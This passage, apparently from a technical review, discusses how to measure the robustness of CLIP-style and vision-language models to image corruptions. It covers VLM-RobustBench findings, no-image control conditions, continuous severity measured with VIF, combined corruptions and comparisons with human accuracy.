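The average radius should not be used to decide which of two models is better, because features that never change are useless. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP solely to keep its features steady under JPEG compression, the average radius fell from 0.084 to 0.01, but accuracy on clean images fell to 0.16%. When they also trained the network to stay close to its original features, the radius fell only to 0.06, and accuracy stayed at 68.0%.

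### Models that answer questions about images

Multimodal models show a similar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* tested 11 of them, from four families, on questions about corrupted images. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require the picture, the strongest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by 0.3 points on average, and the strongest shot noise by 5.1 points. Upsample, a resampling corruption, lowered them by 28.7 points. Exposure to JPEGs in training might explain the models' tolerance of JPEG compression, but resized pictures are common on the web too, so it can't be the full explanation.

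Glass blur did the most damage at the lowest severity, where it lowered nine models' scores by an average of 8.1 points. In the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families, the loss shrank as severity rose. The paper treats this as a difference between what looks severe to people and what is hard for models. The same pattern would appear if the severity levels were not ordered by how much they change the image, so a tester who sees it should measure the change at each level.

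A question may also be answerable from its text. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions from university subjects. On MMMU-Pro, the smallest Qwen3-VL model lost 7.4 points under the strongest elastic transformation and 7.1 points with no picture. Although the loss was moderate, the distorted picture was no more useful to the model than a missing one, since a 0.3-point difference on 532 questions is too small to be meaningful. Tests of multimodal models should therefore include a condition without images.

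Other researchers have begun to use ImageNet-C's approach for these models. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts it into a repeatable test across several multimodal benchmarks. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark of 14 corruptions, in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. It also summarises a test of 84 CLIP models, in which the design of the image encoder strongly affected how sensitive a model was to blur.

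### Testing without knowing the training data

A tester who cannot inspect the training data can still make a test less dependent on them. One way is to vary the strength continuously, since a model may have learned to handle the few strengths that benchmarks use. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, did this for 14 corruptions and 21 networks, including CLIP and DINOv2. They drew strengths at random and measured the visible damage to each image as

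$$v=\max(0,\,1-\mathrm{VIF}),$$

where VIF, visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. They fitted a smooth, falling curve $a(v)$ to the accuracies and reported the area under it, $\int_0^1a(v)\,dv$.

ImageNet-C's five levels cover only 44% of this range for Gaussian noise and 56% for Gaussian blur. The noise levels leave out almost all of the weaker half. Two versions of a noise-trained network had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one did better over the full range.

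Combining corruptions is another way to make the images less familiar. If 1% of 400 million pictures are blurred, 1% are noisy and the two occur independently, 4 million are blurred but only 40,000 are both blurred and noisy. In practice the two occur together more often, because dim light causes both. A less natural combination, such as a different motion blur in each colour channel followed by noise, should be much rarer. Arif and colleagues tested an image classifier on combinations of up to four corruptions at fixed strengths. LAION-C, *VLM-RobustBench* and the studies by Liu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues apply one distortion at a time.

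If people recognise an object in a corrupted image and a model does not, the image still contains enough information to identify the object, and the model has failed to use it, whatever its training data. If the model does better than people on the same images, the reason may be that it saw similar corruptions during training.

Li and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both compared people with networks, with different results. Shen and colleagues collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted images from 7,718 people online, who saw each image for only 0.2 seconds. No network matched human accuracy over the full range of corruption, and the gap was largest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people only when $v$ exceeded 0.85. In Li and colleagues' study, people did worse than networks on several LAION-C distortions, despite having far more time than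 Shen and colleagues allowed for ordinary noise and blur. The studies also tested different networks, so viewing time and distortion type cannot explain the whole difference in results.

Human tests can require less data than this. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference among people's accuracy curves for four kinds of noise, or among those for five kinds of blur, and propose reusing one set of human answers within each group. But the networks responded differently to Gaussian and uniform noise, so each model still needs testing on both.

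A tester could combine all three methods in the 36-cell grid of blur and noise described earlier. Collecting 400 human answers per cell would give a margin of error of about ±5 percentage points. This would take 14,400 answers, or 24 people if each gave 600, as Li and colleagues' participants did. With the same number of people, the tester could also cover the values between the grid's levels by choosing the blur and noise strengths at random for each image and fitting a smooth surface to the answers.
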